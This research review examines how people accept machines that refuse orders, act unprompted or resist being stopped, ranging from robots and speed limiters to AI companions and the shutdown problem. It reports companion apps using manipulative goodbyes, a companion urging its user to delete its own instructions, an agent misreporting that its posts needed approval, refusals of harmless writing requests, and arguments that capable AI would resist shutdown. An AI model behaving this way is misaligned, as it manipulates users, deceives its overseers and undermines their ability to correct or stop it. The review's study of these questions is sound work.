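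During the last 90 seconds, the robot might reject a command that conflicted with what it was doing. It apologised and gave a reason, for example that it could not stop because it was trying to find a transmission location. This is closer to resisting interruption than anything in the switch-off experiments, since such a robot may keep moving after a person says "stop". However, the robot was only refusing to halt one activity, and the students had no reason to try to shut it down.

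| | Robot that could set aside commands | Robot that always obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Commands given | 54.4 | 79.9 |
| "Helpful" (1 to 9) | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| "Acted like a member of the team" (1 to 9) | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| "Cooperative" (1 to 9) | 7.0 | 4.3 (difference not significant) |
| "Annoying" (1 to 9) | 2.7 | 4.8 (difference not significant) |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1 to 9) | 4.6 | 4.7 |

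The result in the last row is surprising because the robot refused commands from nine of the ten students, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the version that never refused. Schermerhorn and Scheutz conclude that people can overlook disobedience when the team benefits. Alternatively, the question may not have measured refusal well. An entirely obedient robot should score close to 1 for disobedience, but the version that never refused scored 4.7. Perhaps students felt disobeyed whenever the robot failed to understand them, which could happen with either version.

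The more independent robot both took the initiative and rejected orders, and only the initiative clearly saved the mission. Students may have valued the initiative enough to forgive the refusals, or they may have approved of both. A third version that searched and transmitted without being asked but obeyed every command would have separated the effect of initiative from the effect of refusal.

With only ten participants, a few different answers could have changed most of these ratings. Schermerhorn and Scheutz thought people might be less relaxed about disobedience from a physical robot in the same room, and they planned a version in which the robot's independent decisions would harm the mission. That version is important because a robot that overrules people for their benefit will sometimes be wrong about what benefits them.

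Still, the result contrasts with the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, in which people became more hostile to robots after reading that they could disregard human commands. Those readers did not learn why a robot would disobey, whereas the students in Indiana heard a reason each time and could see that the mission was running out of time. A refusal with an obvious purpose may alarm people much less than simply knowing that a robot can refuse.

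Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, consider a robot that argues with its operator instead of overruling them. They expect robots that can reason about ethics to come into conflict with people over whether an order is moral. Ideally, they would have the robot talk the person out of the order. Their experiment concerns whether a robot can persuade people, which is a separate question from whether it should ever disobey them.

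In these experiments, a person orders a humanoid robot to knock down three towers of aluminium cans, including one it has just built. The robot protests about its own tower, but knocking it down would harm nobody. People who relent may be showing the same sympathy as those who left Nao on, rather than accepting a moral argument. To test whether robots can persuade people with moral arguments, researchers would need an order that seems wrong for reasons unrelated to the robot's feelings.

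### When a chatbot says no

Most people are far more likely to meet a refusal from a chatbot than from a robot. Sometimes the chatbot refuses because it doesn't know the answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of refusal with 599 US adults, who each read an AI's responses to 18 questions on subjects such as health and law. Some responses were correct and others contained invented facts. Depending on the group, none, two or four were refusals, with or without a short explanation that the AI had found too little information or conflicting information.

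People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they seem to have preferred an answer they doubted to no answer.

Explanations helped only when the chatbot rarely refused. With two refusals in 18 responses, explanations raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Even 1.91 is a low score, so explained refusals were less irritating but still unwelcome. The robot on the imaginary planet also gave reasons, but it was working to save the mission, while the chatbot offered its users nothing in exchange.

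Yet people's overall opinion of the AI was about the same whether it refused often, seldom or never. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the system that never refused. Evidently, people can be annoyed by a single refusal and still accept the product. However, the participants had less at stake than ordinary users, because they had not chosen the questions and the answers they read were prepared in advance.

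A refusal is harder to accept when the user knows the AI could do the task. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) asked 22 creative writers to bring harmless requests from their own work, such as outlining a plot or polishing a paragraph, to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to refuse. The chatbot said that it lacked human experience, or that relying on AI for such a task was inappropriate, and suggested other activities to try. Its tone varied from humorous to scolding.

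The writers did not reject the refusals outright. Qin and colleagues judged acceptance by how willing a writer was to reflect on a refusal rather than ignore it or turn to another AI. Writers were more receptive when the AI's reason for refusing matched what they already believed about writing. Many agreed that finding new ideas should be their own work, but expected the AI to comply when they wanted a fact or a grammar check. Timing also mattered, but its effect varied between writers. One feared giving up if the AI refused at the start, when ideas were still unclear, while another found refusals most irritating once the idea was clear and only the writing remained.

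Participants also disagreed about how the AI should refuse. Those who regarded it as a tool wanted a brief, factual refusal and disliked being told what was appropriate, which one of them called scolding. Others wanted it to be warm, like a friend, and a few enjoyed being provoked. The researchers had warned that refusals can cause reactance, and people who see the AI as a tool seem likely to react this way when it lectures them.

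These writers had agreed to spend hours reading refusals, and no deadline depended on the answer. They could also have taken the same request to another chatbot. That freedom probably makes a refusal much easier to accept, but someone who can stop a machine only by asking it to stop would not have that freedom.

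## Drivers and pilots whose vehicles can overrule them

Some cars and aircraft act without being asked, and a few keep acting while the driver or pilot tries to do something else. Drivers and pilots have used these vehicles for weeks or years, so their opinions are less hypothetical than most opinions about household robots. The vehicles have weak autonomy at most, because engineers or lawmakers fixed their goals in advance.

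### Cars that hold drivers to the speed limit

Intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) systems determine the local speed limit, usually from satellite positioning and a digital map. The mildest version warns drivers who exceed the limit. A stronger version stops the car from accelerating past the limit unless the driver overrides it. The strongest has no override, although the "mandatory" limiters that researchers tested on the road usually gave drivers some way to override them in an emergency.

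In the French LAVIA trial, which ran mainly in 2005, volunteers from the Versailles area swapped their own cars for specially equipped ones for eight weeks. After two weeks of getting used to the car, they spent two weeks with speed warnings, two with a speed limiter they could switch off and two with a limiter that was always on. With either limiter, they could still briefly exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator hard (a "kick-down"). For *Carnet de route du LAVIA*, Pianelli and Saad (2006) asked 87 drivers after each of the last three stages whether they would accept that version of the system in their own car.

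Other researchers have estimated how much each version would improve safety. In *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, Carsten and Tate predicted how much fatal accidents in Britain would fall if every vehicle had the system. In *Stakeholder perspectives on the adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance*, Day, Norman and colleagues (2024) cite later estimates for serious injuries.

| | Warning only | Limiter with an override or off switch | Limiter always on |
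|---|---|---|---|
| Would certainly accept it (Pianelli and Saad) | 70% | 45% | 38% |
| Would not accept it (Pianelli and Saad) | 6% | 11% | 26% |
| Predicted fall in fatal accidents (Carsten and Tate) | 18% | 19% | 37% |
| Estimated fall in serious injuries (cited by Day and colleagues) | 3% | 12% | Up to 29% |

Acceptance falls and the expected benefit rises as the driver loses control. The two sets of estimates differ on how much warnings help, but in both, the benefit roughly doubles when the driver can no longer override the system.

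The French trial comes close to making the comparison missing from the experiments with fictional assistants. Its two limiters had the same goal and held the car back in the same way, but only one had an off switch. Certain acceptance was 7 points lower for the limiter without the switch, and outright refusal was more than twice as high. Replacing the warning with a limiter reduced support more, by 25 points, even though drivers could switch that limiter off. Drivers apparently disliked the intervention itself, and the missing switch increased their opposition. However, they tried the always-on limiter last, so some of the extra refusals may reflect weariness with the trial.

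The safety estimates assume that nobody can get round a mandatory limiter, but the French drivers could. Removing the off switch made the limiter less popular without making it more effective. When Lassarre and Romon analysed the cars' recordings for *Carnet de route du LAVIA*, they found that both the switchable and the always-on limiter cut the time spent speeding by about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for warnings. When drivers did speed, the switchable limiter reduced their excess speed by 2 km/h and the always-on one by about 1.4 km/h. Drivers used the kick-down 6.7 times an hour with the always-on limiter and 5 times an hour with the switchable one, which they turned off for only 6.8% of their driving time on average.

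A speed limiter that drivers cannot override can make overtaking more dangerous. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *Executive Summary of Project Results*, put 26 people in a driving simulator behind slow cars on a country road. With a limiter they could not override, they attempted only about half as many overtakes, which is good for safety, but those attempts were riskier. The drivers stayed longer in the hatched area where the overtaking lane ended, and there were some signs that they cut in more sharply. When they could override the limiter, they switched it off to overtake.

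### When the limiter acts

Drivers also care how far over the limit they can go before the system steps in. Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *ISA in the USA*, randomly assigned 1,802 US drivers to read about a warning, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a limiter. Just over 60% found the warning acceptable, compared with about half for each of the other two. That gap mostly disappeared when they adjusted for other differences between respondents. The threshold had a larger effect. Only a quarter to a third of each group would accept intervention at 1 or 2 mph over the limit, but majorities would accept it at 10 mph over.

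In this survey, drivers could turn off all three systems for the length of a trip, so the results show how people feel about degrees of intervention when they have an off switch, but not how they feel about losing it.

In a University of Leeds study summarised by the European Transport Safety Council, drivers rated speed control as the most acceptable design and found sound warnings and a vibrating pedal annoying. People who try a system may prefer a car that quietly stops accelerating to one that keeps beeping. Survey respondents who only read about a warning may not consider how often they would hear it.

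The EU has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in all new cars since July 2024. According to Day and colleagues, a draft of the law called for speed limiters that drivers could override, but the final version lets manufacturers install systems that only warn the driver. Day and colleagues think the draft would probably have been better for safety.

### Attitudes after weeks of use

The longest British trials tested whether people get used to a limiter. Carsten and colleagues gave 79 drivers a car for six months, with an overridable limiter active for the middle four. After a month with the limiter, drivers rated it less useful than they had expected, but their ratings then recovered and stayed high. Their satisfaction also dipped slightly before improving, and it was highest a month after the limiter had been switched off. Drivers may have missed the limiter, or they may have judged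 it more kindly once it no longer held them back.

By the end, drivers intended to speed less than before, but they believed more strongly that speeding would make them feel good. This could be reactance to the limiter, though the researchers did not test this. The same project also put a limiter in a delivery truck, whose only driver disliked the idea from the start and liked it even less after six weeks.

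*Driver acceptance of mandatory intelligent speed adaptation* (Katteler, 2005) describes a trial of a stricter limiter in Tilburg, the Netherlands. Drivers could overrule it only with an emergency button, and 120 people each drove with it for six weeks. Support was 84% before the trial, 73% shortly before the drivers received their cars, 65% while they were using them and 68% two months later.

More than half of the fall in support for the limiter came before anyone had driven with it. Support also fell among neighbours who never used the limiter but shared the roads with cars that had it. The researchers had randomly assigned households in the district to the two groups, and support ended at about the same level in both. Katteler attributes the high starting figure to publicity in the district, since only about 54% of people elsewhere were in favour at that point. Support elsewhere later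 fell to between 41% and 45%.

Katteler concludes that experience with the limiter increases acceptance. The comparison with the neighbours supports only the weaker claim that driving with the limiter for six weeks made little difference beyond hearing about it and encountering it on the road. Of the drivers asked, 58% said they had come to like the system more and 15% said less, which is hard to reconcile with the falling figures. Much of the support was also shallow, as 41% of the drivers approved of the limiter without regarding speeding as much of a problem. Still, support was higher than nine of the 17 stakeholders had expected before the trial, when they predicted that at most 35% of drivers would accept a mandatory limiter.

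### Who uses the override

An override makes a limiter more acceptable partly because it lets the people who most need the limiter avoid it. The drivers who used the override most in the British trials were young people, men, and those who had said they intended to speed. *Would those who need ISA use it* reports that drivers who enjoyed speeding were less likely to turn on a voluntary system. Comte (2001) found that an override increased acceptance particularly among people who admitted to speeding.

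A better reason for drivers to dislike a limiter may be that other cars don't have one. Tilburg's drivers complained of impatient motorists close behind them, and the French drivers said they would accept limiters more readily if every car had one. This may explain why slightly more participants in the British trials approved of making everyone use a limiter (56%) than would have a voluntary one in their own car (54%). A person can sensibly support a rule that binds all drivers while not wanting to drive the only slow car on the road. The same reasoning may apply to AI products if users fear that a cautious agent would leave them behind competitors with less cautious ones.

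### A fighter aircraft that takes the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, protects US fighter pilots from flying into the ground, which can happen in a sound aircraft if the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to The National Interest's *Survivability*, an onboard computer calculates where the aircraft would hit the ground if it continued on its current path. If a collision is coming and the pilot fails to react, the system takes over and steers the aircraft away. Pilots can override the manoeuvre.

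Giving the pilot the chance to react first matters because fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose. A system that pulled up whenever the ground was close would interrupt them constantly and could ruin an attack run. Auto-GCAS waits until the last moment, so it mostly acts when the pilot would want it to but cannot say so. Letting the pilot override it barely reduces safety in the worst case, since an unconscious pilot will not use the override.

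In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues report that test pilots' trust in the system depended on an algorithm free of nuisance activations (recoveries when the pilot was in no danger), escape manoeuvres that matched how pilots prefer to fly, and training that demonstrated and verified the system's reliability. These findings explain how an aircraft can take control from a highly skilled pilot without causing resentment, by doing what the pilot would have done, and only when the pilot has not done it.

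Test pilots are unusual, however, because they know the system far better than a driver knows a speed limiter, and finding its faults is part of their job. The paper is also a case study of trust, with no comparison group that flew without an override or with frequent false alarms, so it cannot show how much each factor contributes.

Rescues give other pilots a reason to trust the system. A cockpit video from 2016 shows it pulling an F-16 out of a steep dive after the student pilot passed out in a hard turn. Drivers have no similar evidence for speed limiters, because nobody can identify a particular crash that a slower journey prevented.

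### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX also wanted to keep the aircraft from stalling, as their MCAS software was designed to do. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018) reports that flight data showed the pilots struggling to control the aircraft as the system kept pushing the nose down.

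Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air Flight 610 crash found that MCAS had relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings (Samoa Observer, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). The pilots had never learned how to respond quickly if the system malfunctioned, according to Euronews (2019). Faulty maintenance also contributed. The final report listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises the report as concluding that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

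Pilots could stop MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor the software used to move the tail surface, and a crew flying the same aircraft the day before had used them. But a pilot who doesn't know that software is moving the tail has to work out within minutes, amid other warnings, that these are the switches to use. Whenever the pilots used their own controls to bring the nose back up, MCAS paused and then started again. The effect was much like resistance, although the software had no goal of defeating the pilots.

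A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Before it returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the sensors indicate a problem, and never to push harder than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Pilots also had to complete new training. These changes address false activation, repeated activation, pilots' ability to override the system, and what pilots are told about it, all of which Auto-GCAS had handled much better.

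The case is weak evidence of whether pilots would have accepted MCAS, because people cannot accept or reject a system they have not heard of. It does show that it is not enough for pilots and the system to share a goal, and that a stop control is of little use to people who do not know what they need to stop.

### Stopping a driverless taxi

Passengers in a driverless taxi have less control than any of these drivers or pilots. They choose the destination, but the car makes every driving decision. A Waymo passenger who wants to get out early can press a button, and the car looks for a safe place to pull over. The delay makes the stop safer, but the passenger may wonder whether the car has registered the request.

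### Why AI with broad goals is different

Pilots may accept Auto-GCAS because it acts rarely, it has saved lives, they know how it works, or they can override it. Since it has all these features, its success does not show which of them an AI agent would need. The speed limiter trials separate the features better, and they suggest that an off switch and a generous threshold each increase acceptance but reduce safety somewhat.

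These features would be hard to copy in an agent with a broad goal, such as running a company's purchasing. A driver can check a limiter against the next road sign, but a manager has no comparable way to check whether the agent was right to drop a supplier. Auto-GCAS can wait until the last moment to intervene because it can calculate that moment from the laws of motion. Nobody can calculate the last moment for an agent to step in and save a business deal, so its designers would have to choose between frequent interventions and late ones.

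Such an agent's value would also be harder to prove. When an F-16 automatically pulls out of a dive, everyone can see that it would otherwise have crashed. If an agent cancels an order to avoid a loss, the manager may doubt that the loss would have occurred. The manager might also not learn of the cancellation for weeks, whereas a driver feels a limiter immediately.

A speed limiter is also simpler to override than an AI agent. Once the driver presses the override button, the limiter has no other way to slow the car. An agent with email, money and software tools may have many ways to pursue the same goal, so blocking one does not guarantee that it will stop. The fact that drivers tolerate a limiter they can override is therefore weak evidence that they would accept an agent whose override might not work.

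## Users of AI companions that start activity or resist goodbyes

Some people already use AI agents with much broader goals than keeping to a speed limit. They set up a language model as a friend or partner, give it a memory and software tools, and let it run while they are away. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, call these systems agentic AI companions. They inspected published code and then interviewed people who had built or modified their own companions.

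### How a companion starts by itself

For the first part of the study, the researchers read the code and written instructions of twelve open-source projects without running them. Four were companions, four were assistants for practical tasks, and one served both purposes. The other three were components that developers can add to other systems.

Several of the projects use a timer, often called a heartbeat, that runs the model even when the user has sent nothing. In a companion called pulse, the model can then explore, create something, contact the user or rest. The code determines when the companion may act, and the model chooses what to do. The assistants work similarly, but they generally need a practical reason to send a message, such as a reminder, while companions may do so for the sake of the relationship. For example, a long silence can prompt Miru to send a greeting.

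Some projects enforce a user's wish for quiet better than others. N.E.K.O's code pauses contact after the user says goodbye. Dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model produces a specific marker for taking no action. The assistant GAIA relies only on a written instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined, which the model may fail to follow. Users cannot tell from a conversation which arrangement they have, so they may accept a companion because it seems restrained, even though nothing guarantees it will stay that way.

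### Why users say the companion decided for itself

In the second part, the researchers interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37, found through posts on one social media platform. Nine described their companion as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before they began building or modifying theirs. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered how the companions worked, which of their actions had seemed independent, and what had gone wrong.

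One participant had briefly mentioned her regret about a school she never attended. When a scheduled program later woke her AI companion, it searched the school's website without being asked, and she was moved that it had remembered. The interviewers asked whether it mattered that a program had triggered the search. She said that "waking him up was programmed", but that what he wanted to do "was something he decided at that moment".

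Her distinction matches how the software works, since she set the timer but did not choose the topic. The companion therefore acted without orders. It is less clear whether the companion chose its own goal, because she had set it up as a partner, and looking into something that mattered to her fits that role.

Understanding the mechanism did not make the companions seem less independent. Another participant said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but her companion felt more like a being with a soul when it expressed itself. Feng and colleagues point out that laws such as California's SB 243 focus on telling users that they are talking to an AI, which these women already knew.

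Some of these users worked to give their companions more independence. One created a file where her companion could record its wishes. The woman whose companion had looked up the school connected the companion to email so it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters.

### Limits and blame

The same women set limits where a mistake could cost money, expose them or damage something. One let her companion order takeaway but had to confirm the payment. Another told hers to delete and revise a forum post that had revealed her occupation. A third restricted hers to reading files after it modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. Feng and colleagues found that users typically introduced enforced limits like this one only after something went wrong.

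A companion can also influence the limits its user sets on it. One woman deleted much of her companion's system prompt, the standing instructions that guide a model, at what she called its "strong suggestion". Another did not want to give her companion a camera, partly because she wanted to look her best in front of it, but she might have considered a camera pointed away from her if the companion had asked strongly enough. Both women made the final decision, but requests from companions they loved could influence them, much as a robot's plea makes some people hesitate to switch it off.

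When something failed, participants mostly blamed the technology rather than the companion's character. One felt hurt when her companion forgot or misunderstood her, but she saw this as an engineering problem and said, "He himself isn't like that." Another, whose companion kept choosing the wrong tools, suspected long prompts, too much context or a weak model. A third thought the underlying model had changed.

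If users credit the companion for a thoughtful choice and blame the engineering for a bad one, they could keep accepting the companion despite many failures. The interviews are only weak evidence of this pattern, because the praise and the blame often came from different people. Users' patience also had limits. The woman whose companion chose the wrong tools began to use it less, and the one who suspected that the model had changed stopped using hers for a while.

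### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People set up the agents, which then post and comment. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) mainly studied why the agents' posts become repetitive, but they also interviewed 11 users and surveyed 53 about how they run their agents.

Many of the interviewees left individual posts to their agents. One avoided giving his agent a narrow task because he wanted to see what it would do without him. Another used his to promote a business and paid little attention to the content of its posts, provided they gained points on the site and nobody flagged them as spam. Others were more careful. One limited what his agent could reveal about him, and another valued consistency because he disliked unpleasant surprises.

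The researchers also had users pass some questions on to their agents. One agent replied that it could not post replies without its user's approval. The user said that there was no approval step and that the agent posted and replied automatically every three hours. This suggests that agents are unreliable sources on how much freedom they have.

Users who did not approve posts could still control their agents by changing the setup. In the survey, 50 of the 53 respondents had done so, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. The Microsoft developers in the earlier survey usually wanted to approve AI's work before it took effect. Moltbook users may need less control over each action because a dull post does far less harm than faulty code.

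Respondents could choose up to two of seven reasons for keeping their agents on Moltbook. About 53% chose experimenting, learning or research, and about 42% chose interacting or taking part in a community (percentages combined from the figures Lai and colleagues give for two subgroups). For users like the interviewee who wanted his agent "to take on a life of its own", unrequested activity is the purpose of having the agent.

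### How far these users represent others

The companion builders and Moltbook users chose agents that act without orders, so their example shows that people can accept such agents, but not how many would. Feng and colleagues invited only people who had sustained a relationship with a companion, so someone who deleted a companion after its first unprompted message would not have qualified.

The Moltbook survey has a similar gap, since it covered only agents still active near the end of the data collection. Most of the roughly 182,000 agent accounts had posted a few times and stopped. Their owners may have disliked what the agents did or got bored. All 11 interviewees were men, and eight worked in technology.

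People may accept an agent's initiative more easily if they set the agent up themselves. These users chose its instructions, and most could change them at any time. An employee whose company installs a self-starting agent has neither advantage and may react quite differently to the same behaviour.

### Companions that object to a goodbye

Companion apps can also make it harder to end a conversation. This is at most a very mild form of resisting interruption, because the user can close the app no matter how the companion replies to a goodbye. Most replies that resist the goodbye are objections, but they can still delay the user.

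De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies to these goodbyes.

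Manipulative replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none, which shows that a companion app can let people leave politely. Flourish focuses on wellbeing, and its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It is unclear from the audit whether the other developers intended the manipulation or whether it emerged from how the models were trained.

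Two preregistered experiments tested how people respond when a companion answers a goodbye manipulatively. In the first, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. They received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In the second, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

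| Tactic | Example from the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in real apps | Average time people stayed (seconds) | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral goodbye | – | 15.9 | 45.6 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43.1 | 47.9 (not significant) |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 41.7 | 70.0 |
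| Pressing the user to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Hinting at something the user would miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 97.8 | 43.0 (not significant) |
| Pretending to restrain the user | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63.3 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Every tactic the researchers tested kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times more engagement, refers to the number of messages. It is so high partly because people sent only 0.23 messages on average after the neutral goodbye.

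### Staying longer and wanting to leave

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they spent more time. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of conversations where people replied, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. A third of those whom the companion pretended to restrain reacted negatively, and one asked whether it was threatening them.

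De Freitas and colleagues interpret the anger as reactance. This is plausible, especially for a reply that tells people they cannot go. But the questionnaire asked only whether people felt angry, aggravated or mad, not whether they felt the companion was threatening their freedom.

A manipulative farewell can therefore prolong a conversation while making people less willing to keep using the app. When a companion pretended to restrain users, they stayed in the chat about four times as long as after a neutral goodbye, but the tactic raised their intention to stop using the app by 28 points. A user who stays to argue, or to say goodbye politely again, adds to the app's usage figures. A company that looks only at those figures could mistake annoyance for acceptance, and it might not connect the farewell with a cancellation weeks later.

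The two results come from different people, so they do not show that those who stayed longest were the most eager to quit. The second group read a fictional exchange and reported what they would do, and nobody tracked whether they deleted a real app.

The hint that the user would miss something had the largest effect on how long users stayed, and it did not measurably raise their intention to leave. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that users may not notice it. But readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they may instead have noticed it and not minded much. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, and it did not make continuing more enjoyable.

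As in the experiments with pleading robots, participants had little reason to be attached to the companion, since they had just met it or only read about it. The companion builders were attached to their companions, but their interviews did not test farewells.

### Users who oppose the retirement of a model

Attachment can also lead users to oppose a company's decision to withdraw a model, even if the model does not resist shutdown the way some AI models have in tests.

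The largest protest concerned GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after they objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026.

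About 40% of the posts clear enough to analyse gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the way the model talked, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, and has so far published only preliminary checks of its accuracy, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

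*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. It also suggests that attachment research supports interpreting the protest as grief rather than a reasoned judgement about lost capabilities. Wu's results fit the warning, but they show that the grief interpretation is too simple. Many users described a relationship, but many also complained about the replacement or about how OpenAI had treated them.

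*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found a similar mixture. Lai, who was not involved in the Moltbook study, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in the first days of the protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model and 13% expressed dependence on it for work. Of the posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", 52% included demands for rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Expressions of grief did not follow this pattern.

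Lai considers this consistent with reactance. But the evidence is weak, because only 31 posts used such strong language, and a person who writes about being forced is likely to write about rights anyway. Both studies of #keep4o also cover people who cared enough to protest, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

Similar protests have followed other withdrawals. On 15 July 2026, at least two Chinese platforms removed humanlike agents that users had created, according to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026). Rules that took effect that day forbid providers from fostering emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners to minors. Some users moved their chat records to programs on their own computers, and others complained to the platforms or sued them. Some insisted that they were defending their intellectual property and were not emotionally dependent. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed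 because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* reports that ChatGPT users objected in November to the planned retirement of older voice modes. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI to keep one of these modes alongside its replacement.

Many people who oppose the retirement of an AI model want to make the choice themselves instead of leaving it to the company, so they do not necessarily want a machine that nobody can stop. In the #keep4o posts that made a demand, users asked for continued access in 42%, for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them in 46%, and for more control over which model they use in 20%.

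Some campaigners now want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes this October proposal, which would end the company's control of the model. People could then run the model on their own hardware, and each could switch off their own copy. But if the model later proved harmful, OpenAI could not withdraw other people's copies.

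## Why interruptibility is treated as a safety property

AI safety researchers want people to be able to stop an AI system mainly because it can turn out to be harmful after people have started using it. They also worry that a capable system might have a reason to resist being stopped, even if nobody built it to protect itself.

The idea of an off switch for intelligent machines dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" in a radio talk. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote the talk in *The Off-Switch Game* and ask when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

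### The argument step by step

The argument for interruptibility assumes that designers make mistakes about goals. For example, if they reward a cleaning robot for leaving no visible dirt, it might learn to sweep the dirt under a rug. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, points out that no simple formula captures what people want in every situation. Developers also create the most capable AI systems by automated trial and error, and even the engineers in charge have little idea what goes on inside them.

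If people can stop a robot that has learned to make dirt disappear, they can limit the damage and correct its goal. But the robot can't make any more dirt disappear while it is off, so stopping it interferes with that goal. The same applies to almost any goal. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A capable system that pursues a goal therefore has a reason to keep people from stopping it, unless its designers build it otherwise.

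Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence because very different final goals lead to the same sub-goals. It does not require fear of death or any other feeling. When Thornley writes that an agent "wants" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

The argument applies only to systems that can influence their own shutdown. Thornley contrasts them with MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that has no information about the possibility of being shut down and no way to prevent it. An agent with internet access might be able to copy itself to another server, disable its off switch, or make promises and threats.

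Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this reasoning needs more premises than its supporters usually state. A system may have several goals, including respecting people's wishes. A robot that values both coffee and its owner's wishes might do better overall by halting when the owner tells it to. Thorstad also notes that a catastrophe would ruin many goals, so a system's reason to stay on during an ordinary errand doesn't show that it would resist being stopped when its actions were about to cause one.

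These objections weaken the claim that resistance is likely, but they depend on the system having learned to care about people's wishes or welfare. If designers often get goals wrong, they may get this one wrong too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well training instils such a goal and whether it holds in new situations.

Thorstad discusses Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's attempt to settle this mathematically. They assume that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the right behaviour in training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those goals favour carrying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption, arguing that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one. Current AI models also apply what they have learned to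 new cases, although imperfectly.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a machine would leave its off switch alone without a rule about switches. In their game, a robot whose only aim is to benefit a person is considering an action, but does not know how much it would help or harm that person. The robot can act immediately and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

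As an illustration, suppose the robot believes that the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Its three options have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

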